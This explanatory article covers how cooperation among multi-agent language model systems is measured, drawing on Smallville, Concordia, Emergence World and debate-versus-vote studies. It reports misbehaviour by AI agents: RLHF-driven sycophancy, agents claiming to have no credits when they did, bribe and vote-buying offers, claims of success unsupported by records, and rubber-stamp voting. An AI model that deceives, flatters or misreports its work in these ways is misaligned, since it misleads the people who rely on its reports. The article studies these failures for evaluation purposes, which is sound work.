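# Evaluating Cooperative Competence in Multi-Agent Language Model Systems

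## What cooperative competence is and why conversation alone does not show it

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce likely continuations of text. Developers now often run several models together so that they can exchange messages, divide up work or argue over an answer. Some of these systems simulate a community of people ("generative agents"), and others have models criticise one another's answers before settling on one ("multi-agent debate"). Cooperative competence is the ability to reach good joint outcomes with others. It is harder to measure than it looks, because language models readily produce cooperative-sounding talk whether or not it leads to such outcomes.

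### From a language model to a team of agents

A language model on its own replies once and stops. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program that calls it repeatedly. On each call, the program gives the model a block of text containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the agent may use (such as web search or a calendar) and a record of what has happened so far. If the model's reply includes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this definition may have settled a decades-long argument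 in computing over what "agent" means, at least among engineers.

The model can take in only so much text at once, a limit known as its context window, and its recall gets worse as the window fills. Agents that run for a long time therefore write notes to a file and reread them later, or replace the older part of the record with a summary. The agent loses any fact that drops out of both the window and the notes. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the surrounding program together. A team of agents can do badly because its note-keeping is poor, even when nothing is wrong with the model.

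A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions or messages affect one another. This definition is broader than Anthropic's, quoted by Willison, in which the agents are "working together", because it also includes agents that compete or get in each other's way. Usually each agent has its own context window, so even two copies of the same model can hold different facts. They can share those facts only through messages or shared files, and much gets lost on the way. In one common design, which Anthropic describes, a lead agent sends out helpers that may each work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of one or two thousand. Each helper has to choose what to include, and a bad choice can cause the team to fail.

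### Payoffs and joint gains

For example, two agents might each have to book the only meeting room in an office, one for the design team and one for the sales team. The room is free at ten and at eleven. Either hour works for both teams, but both prefer ten. If both agents ask for the same hour, the requests block each other and neither team meets. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent or the people it acts for. In the table, the first number is the design team's payoff and the second is the sales team's.

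| | Sales asks for ten | Sales asks for eleven |
|---|---|---|
| Design asks for ten | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Design asks for eleven | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

*Cooperative Agents*, part of an online course by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the same payoffs for a textbook game in which two friends want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

This is a mixed-motive task because the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want to avoid a clash, but each wants the ten o'clock slot. If both agents instead worked for an office manager who cared only that both meetings took place, it would be a shared-goal task, in which all agents want the same outcome. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines "the same outcome" strictly. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win do not have a shared goal, but teammates who win or lose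 the prize together do. Agents that share a goal can still fail to coordinate. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both safe conventions, but two drivers who want to avoid a collision can still crash if each follows a different one.

Some outcomes can be improved for at least one agent without making any other worse off. If u_i(x) is agent i's payoff in outcome x, then outcome y is a Pareto improvement on x when u_i(y) ≥ u_i(x) for every agent and u_i(y) > u_i(x) for at least one. Moving from a clash (0, 0) to either of the workable bookings is a Pareto improvement. Moving from (2, 1) to (1, 2) is not, because the design team's payoff falls from 2 to 1, and the definition does not help choose between the two.

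*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out much of this field's vocabulary, defines cooperation as agents arriving at a mutually beneficial set of actions when a worse one was possible. A task that goes well whatever the agents do therefore cannot measure their cooperation. Neither can a game of pure conflict such as two-player chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

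### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues break cooperative competence down into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and use small games to show why each is needed.

Understanding means correctly accounting for the consequences of one's actions, what others will do, and the beliefs and preferences behind their behaviour. For example, suppose two researchers are choosing a problem to work on. One wants to work on problem C whatever the other does, while the other is happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second researcher does not know the first one's preference, they may end up on different problems. Both would then lose because of the missing information, even though their interests are compatible.

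In other games, players know all the payoffs but can still fail to coordinate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together earn 1 each, a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2, and hunting hare yields 0 whatever the partner does. Hunting stag therefore makes sense only if the partner is more than about 55% likely to join. Communication solves this problem because a hunter who says "stag" does best by following through if the partner believes it, which gives the partner good reason to believe it. Messages also need common ground, meaning enough shared background for the receiver to know what the words refer to. For example, an agent with no record of which room is usual can't tell what "the usual room" means.

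In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 1.5 and leaves the other with −0.5. Defecting earns 0.5 more whatever the other player does. Both players already know everything relevant, so better understanding or more conversation does not change this. Commitment does help. If one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other then chooses between earning 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A language model agent commits itself when it makes a booking it cannot cancel, but not when it writes "I'll take eleven", because that message does not constrain what the model produces on the next call.

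Institutions are the rules, norms and conventions that structure what agents do. The room problem would be nearly trivial with a rule that the first agent to ask gets the hour, or with calendar software that keeps the first request and rejects the second. Because much of an institution lies outside any single agent, a high test score may be due to the calendar software rather than the agents' competence.

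### Competence, willingness and skill at the task

An agent can have all the abilities above and decline to use them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals from a funder in this field, separates capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which are what it tends to do. Cooperative propensity is how far an agent tends to act for joint benefit when it is able to. Skill at the task itself (operating the calendar, writing the code, doing the sum) is a third thing, and the room example shows how each can fail while the other two are in order:

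- Propensity fails. The design agent announces that it is asking for ten. The sales agent works out that a second request for ten will block both teams, and sends one anyway.
- Competence fails. Both agents are willing and both can work the calendar. Each warmly offers ten to the other, thanks it for being so flexible, and asks for eleven.
- Task skill fails. The agents agree that design takes ten and sales takes eleven, which is a perfectly good plan. The sales agent then enters the wrong week.

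In every case at least one team has no meeting, and the most polite exchange may well be the one in which the agents lacked competence.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) distinguishes unwillingness to cooperate from inability. Its agents need information that others hold, and the sender loses nothing by sharing it. An agent that has the information, receives a request for it and still withholds it is unlikely to be protecting its own score.

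An agent can be too willing to cooperate. One that cooperates in every Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to exploit, and the Cooperative AI Foundation doubts that many people would deploy it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) accounts for this with a scale from −3 (extreme non-cooperation) to +3 (extreme over-cooperation) and tasks that an agent will get wrong if its bias is too strong in either direction. Cooperative behaviour also does not always indicate willingness. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli warns that agents may appear to cooperate merely because they are too poor at strategy to pursue their own goals. Testers could then be falsely reassured, since a more capable successor might behave quite differently.

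### Why agreeable talk is weak evidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a vast collection of human writing, including emails, meeting minutes and negotiations. Phrases like "Good point, let me build on that" are common in this writing, so a model can produce one without making any use of the point.

Later training may add a pull towards agreement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from their choices to give each reply a score (the reward), and developers then adjust the language model towards replies that score highly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases sycophancy, by which they mean endorsing a user's belief even when it is false. Let A be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it does not, let r be the reward, and let β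 measure how hard training pushes towards reward. For small β,

change in the average of A ≈ β × Cov(A, r),

where the covariance is taken over the replies the model gave before this training. On questions that contain a false belief, then, sycophancy rises if replies that go along with the belief earn more on average than replies that correct it. The effect all but vanishes where the model already corrects the belief nearly every time, because there are hardly any agreeing replies for the reward to favour.

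*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the replies people prefer are only modestly more agreeable than the ones they reject, often in cases where agreement is right, so a liking for flattery is too simple an explanation. Other pressures toward agreement include automated graders instructed to reward empathy or harmony, and user profiles placed in the model's context. Both papers deal with a model answering a human user. A message from another agent also enters the context window as text, so a similar pull between agents seems likely, but neither paper tests this.

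Bhattacharjee and colleagues' treatment of agreement does carry over directly. Agreement is helpful when the claim is correct and a failure when it is wrong, even if the wording is identical. Counting how often agents agree therefore measures very little unless the claims are checked independently. The same is true of disagreement and of silence. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road, for example, coordinate well without speaking.

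What an agent says it did can also differ from what it actually did. Anthropic separates the transcript, the full record of what an agent wrote and did, from the outcome, the state of the world at the end. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. With several agents, the discrepancy can grow because one agent may take another's report of success as fact and build on it.

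### Ground truth

Ground truth is a standard of success that the tester fixes independently of what the agents say. The main kinds are:

- known answers, such as the solution to a mathematics problem that the tester already has;
- automatic tests, such as a program that checks whether the team's code works;
- computed optima, meaning the best result any team could reach, which an algorithm works out separately;
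- game payoffs, the points each agent earns under rules that the tester sets before play;
- human data, records of what real people said or did, for systems meant to simulate them.

An evaluator can check the two booking agents' work in a few seconds by opening the calendar and seeing whether both meetings are on it. Asking another language model to read the conversation and rate the teamwork cannot replace this check, because the rating would be based only on what the agents said.

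### Good for whom?

Dafoe and colleagues warn that the competence that helps participants reach a good joint outcome can hurt everyone else. Students who share answers in an exam are cooperating, and so are firms that collude to fix prices. The same abilities also help in making threats, because understanding what someone wants makes them easier to threaten, and an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

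Their tentative view is that large and widely spread gains in cooperative competence do more good than harm. They argue that cooperators benefit by definition, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about level. The argument depends heavily on the gains being widely spread, which a test of one team doesn't measure. Two booking agents could reserve a room for the entire week, split the hours between design and sales, and earn full marks on both teams' payoffs while leaving a third team without a room. The test's designer has to decide whether to include the third team's payoff in the score.

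## Building a simulation of people from language models

An agent that simulates a person over several days makes hundreds of decisions, and for each one the program around it must select a small part of the agent's past to show the language model. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, developed a way to do this that many later simulations of communities borrow from. They put 25 agents in Smallville, a virtual town that looks like a simple video game and has houses, shops, a college and a cafe. They ran the simulation for two days of game time on gpt-3.5-turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT. Each agent starts with a paragraph about its job, family and acquaintances, which the program splits into the agent's first memories. The paper describes the agents as making breakfast and asking each other out on dates, but a footnote explains that this wording is shorthand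 and does not imply human-like agency.

### What an agent remembers

The memory stream is a running list, in plain English, of what the agent has done and perceived. An entry might be "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries" or "The refrigerator is empty". The program records when it created each entry and when it last retrieved it. Agents perceive only what is within a set distance, so their lists differ, and news has to spread through conversation.

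The list soon outgrows the model's context window. Park and colleagues found that a summary of the whole list made an agent's answers vague, so the program scores every memory and gives the model the highest-scoring ones that fit.

The score adds up recency, importance and relevance. Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory enters the list; the prompt gives brushing teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the agent's current situation. The program turns both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings, and takes their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. It then rescales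 each quantity x across the memories,

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min),

so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and computes

score = recency′ + importance′ + relevance′.

The general formula puts a weight on each term, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1.

Suppose an agent called Dana has three memories, and the question is what Dana will do this evening. The memory of an invitation has a raw recency value of 0.860, the memory of a coffee 0.995 and the memory of an exam 0.951.

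| Memory | Hours since retrieval | Importance | Cosine similarity | Recency′ | Importance′ | Relevance′ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour invited Dana to a party tonight | 30 | 5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.50 |
| Dana is drinking coffee | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Dana has an exam tomorrow | 10 | 9 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.17 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, it includes the exam and leaves out the invitation, even though the invitation is the most relevant of the three. If another guest mentions the party an hour beforehand, the program retrieves the invitation. The invitation's recency′ then rises to 1, and the exam's falls to 0 because the exam has now gone longest without retrieval. The invitation scores 2.5, the exam 1.5 and the coffee 1.

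A reminder can therefore determine whether an agent keeps an appointment. Rescaling strengthens this effect. Raw recency falls only from 1 to about 0.79 over two game days, but the rescaled values run from 0 to 1, so recency can contribute as much as importance.

A real prompt holds many memories, but retrieval can still miss relevant ones. When Park and colleagues asked the agent Tom about a Valentine's Day party, it replied that it was unsure whether there was one, but that it had to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella there. The program had retrieved the plan to talk but not the memory of the party, so Tom didn't know whether a joint activity it had agreed to was happening.

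### From memories to plans and conversations

An agent that has only raw observations judges other people badly. When asked whom it would spend an hour with, the agent Klaus named Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour it often passed in the corridor. When it could also reflect on its observations, Klaus instead chose Maria, who shares its enthusiasm for research.

The program starts a reflection when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a game day. It shows the model the agent's 100 latest memories and asks for three high-level questions that those memories could answer. It then retrieves memories for each question, and the model writes conclusions and lists the memories that support each one. The program adds these conclusions to the memory stream, where later reflections can build on them. This step matters for cooperation because it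 lets an agent infer what a neighbour cares about from separate observations. The design has no separate step for checking conclusions, so wrong ones can enter the stream too.

Planning keeps behaviour consistent over time. Without a plan, the agent Klaus would eat lunch at 12, again at 12:30 and again at 1, because lunch is plausible at each of those times. To make a plan, the program gives the model a description of the agent and a summary of the agent's previous day, and asks for the new day's agenda in five to eight parts. The description includes the agent's recent experiences. The program has the model break the agenda into hours and then into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. An invitation from the day before affects the agenda only if the description or the summary includes it, or if something later causes the agent to replan.

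At each time step, the program also prompts the model to decide whether the agent should react to what it perceives. For this decision, the program retrieves memories about the agent's relationship with whoever is nearby and about what that person is doing. If the agent reacts, the model rewrites the agent's plan from that moment on. If the reaction is to speak, the model writes the first line from a summary of what the speaker remembers about the other person. The other agent's program treats the remark as an event, retrieves that agent's memories of the speaker and determines whether the agent answers. In one case, Sam met Latoya in the park, heard about a photography project and later asked how it was going.

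Conversation of this kind gives agents common ground but does not commit them to anything. When an agent says "I'll be there", the statement is stored as an entry in its memory stream, and it affects what the agent does only if it is retrieved and used in planning at the right time.

### A referee for the simulated world

Smallville has few ways of enforcing its rules. Some agents walked into shops after closing time, and others entered a one-person bathroom that another agent was already using. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library that adds a referee called the game master, after the person who runs the story in a tabletop game such as Dungeons & Dragons.

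An agent in Concordia writes in plain English what it is trying to do. The game master, which also runs on a language model, decides what actually happens. If a is the attempted action and e is the event, then

a ~ p(· | the agent's current context)

e ~ p(· | the state of the world, a),

where p is the language model and ~ means that the program samples a text from it. "Asks for the room at ten" would be an a, and "Design has the room at ten" would be an e. The game master then works out which agents noticed the event and sends each of them an observation. It also updates what the paper calls grounded variables, such as money, votes and possessions, which ordinary program code can track exactly. An agent that tries to spend more money than it has can be told that the action is invalid.

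Grounded variables, such as account balances, let an evaluator check whether an agent made a payment or only promised one. In one example supplied with Concordia, an agent named Alice uses a calendar app to arrange a meeting with Bob, and the app can be real code that stores appointments. The library also allows an agent to merely write that it used an app. Vezhnevets and colleagues point out that an invitation written this way can't reach anyone else, because no software exists to deliver it.

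The game master also has to settle conflicts. Suppose the design and sales agents both request the room for ten o'clock. Calendar code would apply a fixed rule, but a language model left to improvise might write that the two teams happily shared the room, leaving no coordination failure to measure. A game master biased towards pleasant outcomes could therefore make incompetent agents look competent.

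Turn order matters just as much, because the same two agents could pass under one order and fail under another. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version of Concordia that lets the designer choose whether agents act simultaneously, in sequence or whenever they like. If the sales agent acts second and can see the calendar, it only has to pick the free hour, but if both agents act at once, each has to predict what the other will do. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) restricts the setting further to reproduce laboratory experiments. Each scene fixes the place, the other characters and the events, while the participants still describe their intentions freely.

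Concordia's agents also differ from the players in game theory. The basic agent chooses an action by answering what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do in that situation. It has no payoff function and does not compare the results of different choices unless the designer adds a component for that. An agent that shares food with a neighbour may do so because sharing fits its character, so the act alone does not show that it worked out the benefits.

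### More agents, richer worlds and longer runs

Simulating two days in Smallville took several days of real time and cost thousands of dollars in model fees. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent.

*Project Sid* (2024), by the company Altera, ran between 10 and more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft. Each agent ran several processes in parallel so that it could respond quickly, but as a result, what an agent said could contradict what it did. An agent asked for a pickaxe might reply "Sure thing!" while its action process sent it off exploring, and the other agent might then try to mine with a pickaxe it didn't have. A chat log would not show this failure, which originates in one agent but harms its partner. Altera fixed it by adding a central controller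 that makes one decision and passes it to both the speech and action processes.

Another part of the design built profiles of the other agents' goals. In villages of 30 agents with the same personality and the same shared goal, lasting roles such as farmer, guard and engineer appeared only when this part was on. A language model assigned the role labels from the agents' stated goals, which would be weak evidence alone, but the agents' actions mostly matched their labels. Farmers gathered seeds, for example, and guards built fences. In another experiment, agents paid about 20% of their goods in tax, as the law required. Their payments fell to 9% after a vote lowered the rate to between 5% and 10%. When the experimenters froze the law, payments did not change.

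Other simulators are much larger. In *AgentSociety*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 10,000 agents and about 5 million interactions. They gave the agents needs, emotions and an economic status that drive their behaviour, and a world with jobs, shops and a city to move around in. They doubt that worlds a language model makes up as it goes along are realistic or objective. *YuLan-OneSim* handles up to 100,000 agents, comes with 50 ready-made scenarios and generates its own simulation code. OASIS, which simulates social media, handles up to a million agents. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, this is possible partly because many agents are idle at any given moment and some actions don't require a call to a language model.

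At this size, researchers can study polarisation, the spread of rumours and herd behaviour, which would hardly appear among 25 agents. But these are properties of crowds, and an evaluator can't infer from a rumour's realistic spread whether any two agents could arrange to meet.

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) used a small population over a longer period, running five worlds of ten agents for 15 days each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each ran all the agents in one world, and the fifth world mixed all four models. Agents need energy to stay alive and can send each other credits. They can also vote on proposals that change the world, for example by adding rules or removing an agent. The program enforces many limits on what agents can do. For example, an agent that is not at the town hall cannot vote, whatever it writes. A database records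 every vote, transfer and message, so the researchers can compare what agents said with what they did.

### How people judged Smallville

Park and colleagues tested Smallville by interviewing its agents after the two days. They asked about the agents' identity, memories, plans, reactions to imagined events and reflections, with questions such as what the agent would be doing at ten the next morning. Each of 100 human raters watched a replay of one agent's life, then ranked five sets of answers from most to least believable. Four sets came from versions of the agent with more or less access to its memory stream. The fifth came from a person hired online who had watched the same replay and answered in character.

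The researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Xbox Live uses to rank players.

| Source of the answers | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full design | 29.89 |
| Without reflections | 26.88 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.21 |

The top three ratings show that each part of the memory system made the answers more believable. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two, the crowdworkers and the model with no memory, so the test does not establish that the crowdworkers did better. It also does not show that the full design is more convincing than people in general, because Park and colleagues meant the crowdworkers to set a standard of basic quality. They replaced four sets of crowdworker answers that fell below that standard.

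Park and colleagues also report that the full design beat the version without memory by about eight standard deviations. In TrueSkill, the standard deviation measures the uncertainty in a rating, and it shrinks as more rankings are added. The figure is therefore good evidence that the full design ranks higher, but a poor guide to how much more believable its answers were.

### Five guests at a party

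The interviews tested agents one at a time. The paper's only measures of coordination come from a Valentine's Day party. At the start of the run, only the agent Isabella had the party in memory, as an intention to hold it at the cafe from five to seven on 14 February. The researchers had also given Maria a crush on Klaus. Isabella invited customers and friends, and Maria helped decorate the cafe and asked Klaus to come along.

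By the end, 13 of the 25 agents, including Isabella, knew about the party. The researchers checked each claim by finding the conversation in which the agent had heard the news. Five of the 12 invited agents turned up.

Park and colleagues interviewed the other seven. Three said they had conflicts, such as the painter Rajiv, who was busy preparing a show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to come. A language model asked for a reason will produce a plausible one whether or not it was the cause, so these answers may be unreliable. If they are accurate, the three with conflicts may have decided sensibly, while the other four wanted to come but failed to plan for it. On that reading, five of the nine agents that were apparently free and willing attended.

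It's hard to say whether that is a good result, because the study had no comparable group of people and counted guests at only one party, in a single two-day run with a 2023 model. The researchers removed reflection and planning only for the interviews, so we don't know whether either one raised attendance. The study did show that agents could remember an invitation, pass it on in conversation and plan around it, so that several arrived at the same place on time.

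Park and colleagues also thought their agents were too cooperative, and suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Other agents suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event to the party, and Isabella rarely refused, even though the ideas did not fit the character. Over time Isabella's stated interests became more like theirs, until it described itself as very interested in literature. This makes it harder for an evaluator to distinguish an agent's propensity to cooperate from its competence at cooperating, because an agent that accepts every proposal can look like an excellent partner until two proposals conflict.

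### Why believability is not competence

An agent's believability rating can go up while its ability to work with others goes down. People forget parties, so an agent that forgets one can be entirely believable, and Rajiv's excuse about the show is what a busy painter might say. An assistant that never lost track of an appointment would be more useful but less like a person. In Smallville, the raters ranked answers to interview questions and did not assess how well the agents kept their appointments.

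Fluent, assertive language can also lead human evaluators to overestimate the quality of what they read, as *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) warns, and language models are very good at writing fluently. Subjective evaluation is still common. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers on generative simulations and found that 15 relied on subjective judgement alone, while another seven used it as their only main method. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model whether its own output was believable.

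*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that researchers often check that individual agents behave believably and then treat the whole simulation as validated. Believability is enough to show that a simulation can produce some phenomenon, which is useful for brainstorming and early prototypes. But it does not show that the phenomenon occurs for the same reasons as in a real community, and forecasts for new conditions depend on those reasons.

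In the 2025 Concordia paper, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish users who want to compare AI systems, users who want a good story and users who want a faithful model of the world, and argue that no single scenario can serve all three equally well. For example, a storyteller can let the game master rescue a failing plan for the sake of the plot, but someone testing cooperation needs to let it fail.

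*Emergence World* shows that what agents say can differ greatly from what happens. The ten Gemini agents all survived, made 281 public posts and declared 43 of a possible 90 relationships, more than the agents in any other world. But Akkil and colleagues found that the elaborate stories these agents told one another had no basis in the recorded state of the world, while thefts, assaults and arson kept rising. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes, cast no votes and all died before the end. That looks like a failure to coordinate, but agents that were individually bad at finding energy would also have died. The Claude agents all survived, and 98% of the votes they cast on 58 proposals were in favor, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of rubber-stamping.

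The worlds' records were most useful for checking deals. The Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Someone reading only the messages would have thought such deals were common. But the records showed only two vote trades across all five worlds, and in one of those the recipient publicly rejected the payment and returned it. No bribe went through. In the Claude world, where no agent committed a recorded crime, the ledger showed 18 cases of agents pleading for credits by claiming they had none left when they still had some.

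These results come from one representative run per world, using AI developers' cheaper models. Akkil and colleagues report that repeated runs followed the same broad pattern with different numbers, and they do not present the results as a ranking of models.

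## Setting up a debate between models and testing it against a vote

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds. A debate is easier to evaluate than a simulated town because the question usually has a known answer. As a control, the evaluator can put the question to the same number of agents, keep them from communicating and take the most frequent answer. This majority vote takes less compute than a debate. If the debate does no better, any gain over a single agent came from asking several times, not from the discussion.

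### How a debate runs

The best-known version comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. It has four steps:

1. The program gives the question to several copies of one language model, usually three. Each copy answers without seeing the others. The answers can differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.
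2. The program pastes the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer.
3. It repeats the second step for a set number of rounds.
4. It takes the most frequent final answer.

One of the paper's examples is a word problem about a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made a mistake in the algebra and answered 225 gems. The other found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answered 595, which is correct. After reading both solutions, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but not the number of emeralds, and changed its answer to 560. After another round, it answered 595. Debate worked as intended here because the wrong solution contained a mistake that a careful reader could find.

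*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) sorts the other choices in setting up a debate into the agents' profiles, who can read whose messages, and how the group reaches a single answer.

On arithmetic problems, Du and colleagues got better results with more agents, and with more rounds up to about four. But if every agent reads every other agent's answer, the total reading grows from six answers per round with three agents to ninety with ten. For larger groups, the researchers had the model summarise the other agents' answers first, which also improved accuracy.

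Debates differ in which answers each agent reads. In a decentralised debate, every agent reads every answer. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only a few neighbours' answers, for example those of the two agents next to it in a ring. In a centralised debate, one agent reads every answer and writes the new answer.

**Roles.** The designer can give all the agents the same instructions or assign them different roles, such as critic and summariser. When Du and colleagues told agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Another method, Multi-Persona, has an "angel" argue for an answer and a "devil" argue against it.

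Tillmann finds three common ways to end a debate and settle on an answer: a majority vote, a judge (usually another model), and consensus, where the debate stops once no model disagrees. Nearly all designs also cap the number of rounds, because the debate may never reach consensus.

Small changes in a prompt's wording affect how readily agents give way. Du and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for an update "based off the opinion of other agents" with one that presented those opinions as "additional advice". The second prompt made agents keep their own answers for longer, and the debates ended in better answers. They found their agents rather agreeable overall and, like the Smallville researchers, suspected that instruction tuning was a cause.

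### Debating to find an answer and debating to inform a judge

The word "debate" also refers to an older proposal with a different purpose. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested having two AI systems argue before a human judge, who would use the arguments to assess work too difficult to check directly. Du and colleagues point out that their agents, by contrast, have no human judge and try to reach a correct answer together.

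The two kinds of debate need different tests. Du's agents share a goal, and their debate succeeds if the group's final answer is right. Debaters before a judge have opposing goals, and their debate succeeds if it helps the judge reach the right verdict, even if the debaters never agree. The natural control is a majority vote for the first kind and a judge who hears no debate for the second. The results below all come from agents working towards a joint answer.

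### The 2023 results

Du and colleagues had three gpt-3.5-turbo agents debate for two rounds. Their tests used 100 arithmetic problems and 100 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K collection. "Reflection" means that a single agent criticises its own answer and tries again.

| Method | Arithmetic | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent with reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% |
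| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

On arithmetic, voting added two points to a single agent's score, while debate added almost fifteen. In some cases every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which a vote cannot do. On the maths problems, however, debate led the vote by only four points, about the standard error of either score.

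The comparison also favoured debate because three agents debating for two rounds make at least six calls to the model, while a vote among three agents takes three. The tests of factual knowledge didn't include a vote, partly because free-form biographies can't be decided by simple majority. Du and colleagues also warned that debates sometimes settled on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirmed.

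### Adding a stronger control

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the debate methods about six calls each. On GPT-4o-mini, the debates beat a single agent that answered directly in 34 of 45 comparisons, in line with earlier reports. Telling the single agent to think step by step reversed the result. No debate method did significantly better than this one-line instruction in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

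Self-consistency, which samples several step-by-step answers from one model and takes a majority vote, did better still. On MMLU with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 82.1%, against 80.7% for a single step-by-step answer and 74.7% for Du's form of debate. The angel-and-devil debate did especially badly on MATH, a set of competition problems, scoring 51.9% against 72.9% for the single step-by-step agent. But Du's method slightly beat self-consistency on MATH, and another debate method, AgentVerse, scored 85.6% on a programming test where the single agent scored 78.1%.

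Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They ran five agents on seven benchmarks and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate.

| Average over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
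| Best centralised debate | 66.7% | 60.9% |

Both models are small. Qwen's best debate setup was decentralised with two rounds, and extending it to five rounds lowered its average to 70.5%. Centralised debate did worse than asking one agent once.

With Qwen, voting's whole lead in the averages comes from the two mathematical benchmarks. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the best debate 76%. On the other five benchmarks, which cover medicine, logic, common sense and judgements of helpfulness, the same debate matched the vote or beat it by up to three points. Those differences are too small to show that debate is better there (on the logic test, the difference was two questions out of 126). With Llama, the vote beat the best debate on six of the seven benchmarks.

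The gap between voting and debate was smaller with larger models. On a common-sense test, three GPT-4 agents scored 87.2% by vote and 87.9% after one round of debate. On arithmetic, they scored 99.7% by vote and 98.7% after debate. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting scored 94.3% on GSM8K and the best debate scored 94.0%, and the two tied at 86.7% on a sentence-completion test.

Some of the clear advantage that Du and colleagues found for debate may have come from the way a program picks the final answer out of each reply. Choi and colleagues scored Qwen's answers to the GSM8K problems in two ways. With the extraction rules from the 2023 work, debate scored 75.3% and the vote 67.0%. When they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and the vote 94.0%. The old rules had marked correct answers wrong, which lowered the vote's score more than debate's,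 perhaps because agents that answer a second time state their answers more cleanly. Du and colleagues used a different model, so this result does not prove that the 2023 gains were an artefact, but it shows that a formatting problem can reverse the ranking.

### Why debate may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical explanation for their results. In their model, an agent has a positive weight for each possible answer. Let a be the weight on the right answer and A the total of all the weights. The agent gives the right answer with probability

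p = a / A.

In each round the agent sees n answers, including its own. It adds 1 to an option's weight each time that option appears. If c of the n answers are right, the agent's new probability of answering correctly is

p′ = (a + c) / (A + n).

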